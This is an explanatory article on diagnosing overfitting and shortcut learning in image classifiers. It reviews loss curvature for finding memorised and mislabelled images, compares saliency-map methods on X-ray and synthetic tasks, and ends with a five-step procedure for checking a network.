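Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure how quickly the gradient changes around an image instead of how much it changes over time. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Input loss curvature is the sum of the squares of all its entries. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so H has over 22 billion entries, but one can estimate the sum without computing them:

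1. Draw a random list v with a +1 or −1 for each pixel value.
2. Change the image by a tiny multiple h of v, and compute how much the gradient of the loss changes. Divided by h, this is approximately Hv.
3. Square the length of the result.
4. Average over several draws of v (ten in the experiments) and over all training epochs.

This works because the random signs make the cross terms cancel. For example, if the rows of H are (2, 1) and (1, 0), the squares of its entries add up to 6. With v = (1, 1), Hv is (3, 1) and its squared length is 10. With v = (1, −1), Hv is (1, 1) and its squared length is 2, so the average of the two squared lengths is also 6.

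Garg and colleagues gave some images in a training set random wrong labels, trained ResNet-18 networks on the set, and ranked its images by curvature. They compared this ranking with one based on how little confidence the network has in each image's label, and with Confident Learning, which looks for label errors using predictions on images left out of training. The table gives each ranking's AUROC, the probability that a wrongly labelled image ranks above a correctly labelled one.

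| Dataset | Wrong labels | Low confidence | Confident Learning | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | 10% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 84.2% | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.3% |

Curvature does best when wrong labels are rare, and loses its advantage over Confident Learning on the CIFAR datasets when 10% of the labels are wrong. These results are much better than VoG's estimated 60%, although the VoG experiment had more label noise.

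A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms. If 1% of CIFAR-100's labels are wrong, 500 images are mislabelled. If the scores of correctly and wrongly labelled images were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 90.9% would mean that finding half of those 500 also flags roughly 1,500 correctly labelled images. A person could check a list of that size, but deleting it automatically would remove mostly correctly labelled images. Garg and colleagues don't claim that curvature is the best way to find wrong labels, and they recommend combining it with other checks.

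They also compared curvature with memorisation scores that Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang published in 2020. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, and computing curvature took a single training run instead of thousands. These similarities are weaker evidence than correlations of the same size would be, because two long lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity without being related. For two independent lists drawn from an exponential distribution, it is about 0.5.

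In networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels. CIFAR-100 had similar pairs, such as the same photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". If two copies are identical, no network can fit both labels. The loss is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of one half, which puts the image right on the decision boundary. High curvature here reflects contradictory labels, and not necessarily memorisation.

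### Curvature can fall as overfitting gets worse

The average over epochs in the last step is essential. On CIFAR-100, the network began to overfit at around epoch 20. The average curvature at the training images rose until then and fell afterwards, but kept rising at the validation images. Someone who measured curvature only at the training images, and only after training ended, could mistake a severely overfitted network for a smooth one.

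Garg and colleagues explain the fall by growing confidence. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, the curvature is

[p(1 − p)]² × ‖w‖⁴

where p is the probability of the correct label. An image with p = 0.999 therefore has a curvature about 8,000 times lower than one with p = 0.9 in the same network.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap between training and validation images in image generators. The researchers trained diffusion models on small sets of photographs and tracked how many generated images were near copies of training images. On small greyscale faces, curvature was similar at training and validation images at first, then separated when copying began to accelerate. In the ImageNet experiments, validation loss kept falling throughout, so it gave no warning. The curvature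 gap may therefore be useful for generators, but a classifier's developer who has labelled validation images can count the errors instead. An individual image's curvature did not predict how often the generator copied it.

*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) provides some theory for why curvature and memorisation should be related. But recent work suggests that finding memorised images may not require pixel gradients. In *Towards Memorization Estimation* (2025), Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues propose the Cumulative Sample Loss, which is an image's loss summed over training. Training already computes these losses, so the method requires almost no extra computation, and they report state-of-the-art results in finding wrong labels and duplicates. Their follow-up, *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, returns to gradients and starts from the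 observation that networks learn highly memorised images later than others.

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) also uses losses instead of pixels, and reports an AUROC of 95.8% for finding 1,000 mislabelled ImageNet images from the variance of each image's loss. Such results are comparable only if they use the same dataset and the same wrong labels. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) points out that different proxies for memorisation are on different scales, so their raw values can't be compared.

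### Maps of X-rays

A network that relies on a shortcut can do well on held-out images that contain the same shortcut, but it fails when the shortcut disappears or no longer indicates the same class. Researchers have often used saliency maps to look for this problem. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* by assuming that these maps can reveal it.

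The first experiment used artificial images with one or two crosses, where the number of crosses determined the class. Each image also had a small box in one of the bottom corners. The box's corner indicated the class in training, but this relationship was reversed in the test images. An ordinary network learned to use the box and got every test image wrong. Several training methods that discouraged the use of pixels outside the crosses fixed this, and networks with better maps generally did better on the test images.

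The X-ray tests were harder. In one, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart, and 90% of the training images with the condition came from one hospital dataset. In the test images, most came from the other. In a second task, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that use a mask, a marked region where the relevant anatomy should be:

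- **Masked** shuffles the pixels outside the mask during training.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the full image and to the shuffled version.
- **GradMask** penalises gradients of the score difference outside the mask.

The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC) for telling sick patients from healthy ones. It also gives the overlap between the mask and the most sensitive pixels in the input gradient, where 1 is a perfect match.

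| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but classified no better than guessing. The best AUC came from ActDiff, whose maps were worse than those from ordinary training. For the heart, the Masked networks had the highest average AUC, although their maps emphasized the shoulders even more than the ordinary networks' maps did. A doctor judging by the maps would probably have rejected the Masked networks.

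One possible reason is that a shortcut may not be confined to one part of the image. If one hospital's X-rays have a different contrast, the heart and lungs look different too, so a network can exploit the contrast while its map highlights the right organ. The maps may also misrepresent what the networks use, as in the feature leakage that Shah and colleagues found. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but either would make the map an unreliable test.

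Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets with large differences between training and test images. The pneumonia boxes also cover only part of the image, so the overlaps are low for every method. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept or reject a network based on where its map is bright.

### Looking for the cause in the training images

A map of a test image also can't highlight a feature that is missing from the image, even when its absence causes the network's mistake. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. They added a red square to the training images of sheep, and the network learned to use it, so it often classified sheep without the square as cows. In one such test image, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because there was no red square to highlight.

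Their method draws the map on a training image instead:

1. Compute the gradient of the test image's loss with respect to the network's weights, and do the same for a training image.
2. Take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If it is positive, a small training step on the training image should also reduce the loss on the test image. If it is negative, the step should increase it.
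3. Differentiate this cosine with respect to the training image's pixels, and average over noisy copies as in SmoothGrad.

The most influential training images for the misclassified sheep were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. A fairer comparison would have included Grad-CAM maps of those training images, which might also have highlighted the square.

Bacha and George also tested the maps on CIFAR-10. They kept only some pixels of a training image, trained the network on it for one step, and measured the change in the test image's loss. Keeping the 20% of pixels the map ranked highest lowered the loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The complete image lowered the loss by 0.218, so the highlighted pixels matter more than random ones but fall far short of the complete image's effect.

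In a further experiment, they added a coloured patch to the dog images in a three-class training set, varying the proportion with the patch from 0% to 100%. As the proportion grew, the network misclassified more of the ships that had the patch, and a larger share of the most important pixels in the training images fell inside the patch. This is encouraging, but the patch was conspicuous and always in the same corner. The method has not yet been shown to find a shortcut as diffuse as a difference in X-ray contrast.

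### Is a noisy map a warning sign?

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence against inferring from a speckled map that a network has learned accidental details, although the paper addresses a different question. Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network. The patch contained no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed. Yet the input gradient in that corner was clearly not zero, and they concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful".

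But a gradient measures what would happen if the pixel changed, and the network may really be sensitive there. In their quantitative test, Kim and colleagues used the same patch for all the training images. Suppose that the first pixel determines the class and the second always has the value 0.7. Then the score difference

f(x) = x₁ − 0.5 + w(x₂ − 0.7)

has the same value on every training image whatever w is. Training has no reason to make w zero. If w is 2, the map correctly shows that the second pixel has twice the effect of the first per unit of brightness, although it never affects a decision in the training data. Convolutional networks make such sensitivity especially likely because they apply the same filters in the corner as everywhere else.

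If the patch had differed between images, a response to it would have disturbed the predictions, and training would have tended to suppress that response. One could determine whether the patch affects a particular network's predictions by changing the patch and recording how much the scores and predicted classes change. Kim and colleagues ran a related test inside a network and found that blanking out its responses to the background reduced the correct class's lead less than blanking out its responses to the object. The background therefore mattered less than the object, but the network may still have used it.

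The RectGrad method produces cleaner maps by blocking gradients through units that contribute little. A cleaner map may be easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the network has overfitted less, because RectGrad doesn't change the network. A network can therefore predict well or badly whether its map is noisy or clean.

### A procedure for one network

The evidence supports using maps to decide what to test, and using other measurements to decide whether there is a problem:

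1. **Compare the errors on training images and held-out images.** Remove duplicates that appear in both sets first. A small gap rules out severe overfitting on images of the same kind, but not shortcuts that work in both sets. If there are no labelled images but several sizes of the network are available, a clear BMD peak can help rule out that a particular size is near the interpolation threshold. It can't replace the test error.
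2. **Test the network on images from another source.** For X-rays, this could be a hospital that contributed no training images. It also helps to include images in which a suspected shortcut points to the wrong class. If accuracy stays high, this rules out heavy reliance on shortcuts that fail in the new images.
3. **Rank the training images by their average loss during training.** Add curvature if there is enough computing time, and have people check the images at the top of both lists. Finding few errors there makes widespread random mislabelling unlikely. It doesn't rule out consistent mistakes, such as labelling every wolf as a husky, because a network can learn those as a general rule.
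4. **Draw maps to find suspicious regions.** Use the score difference between the two classes in question, and a method that has passed a well-chosen randomisation test. For mistakes, also map the most influential training images, since the cause may be absent from the test image. This step rules out nothing by itself.
5. **Change the suspicious regions and count how often the predicted class changes.** Try removing the region, replacing it with the same region from another image, and pasting it into images of other classes. If the class hardly ever changes, this rules out strong reliance on that region alone, for the changes and images tried. The network may still use it in combination with other regions, so it's worth changing several at once.
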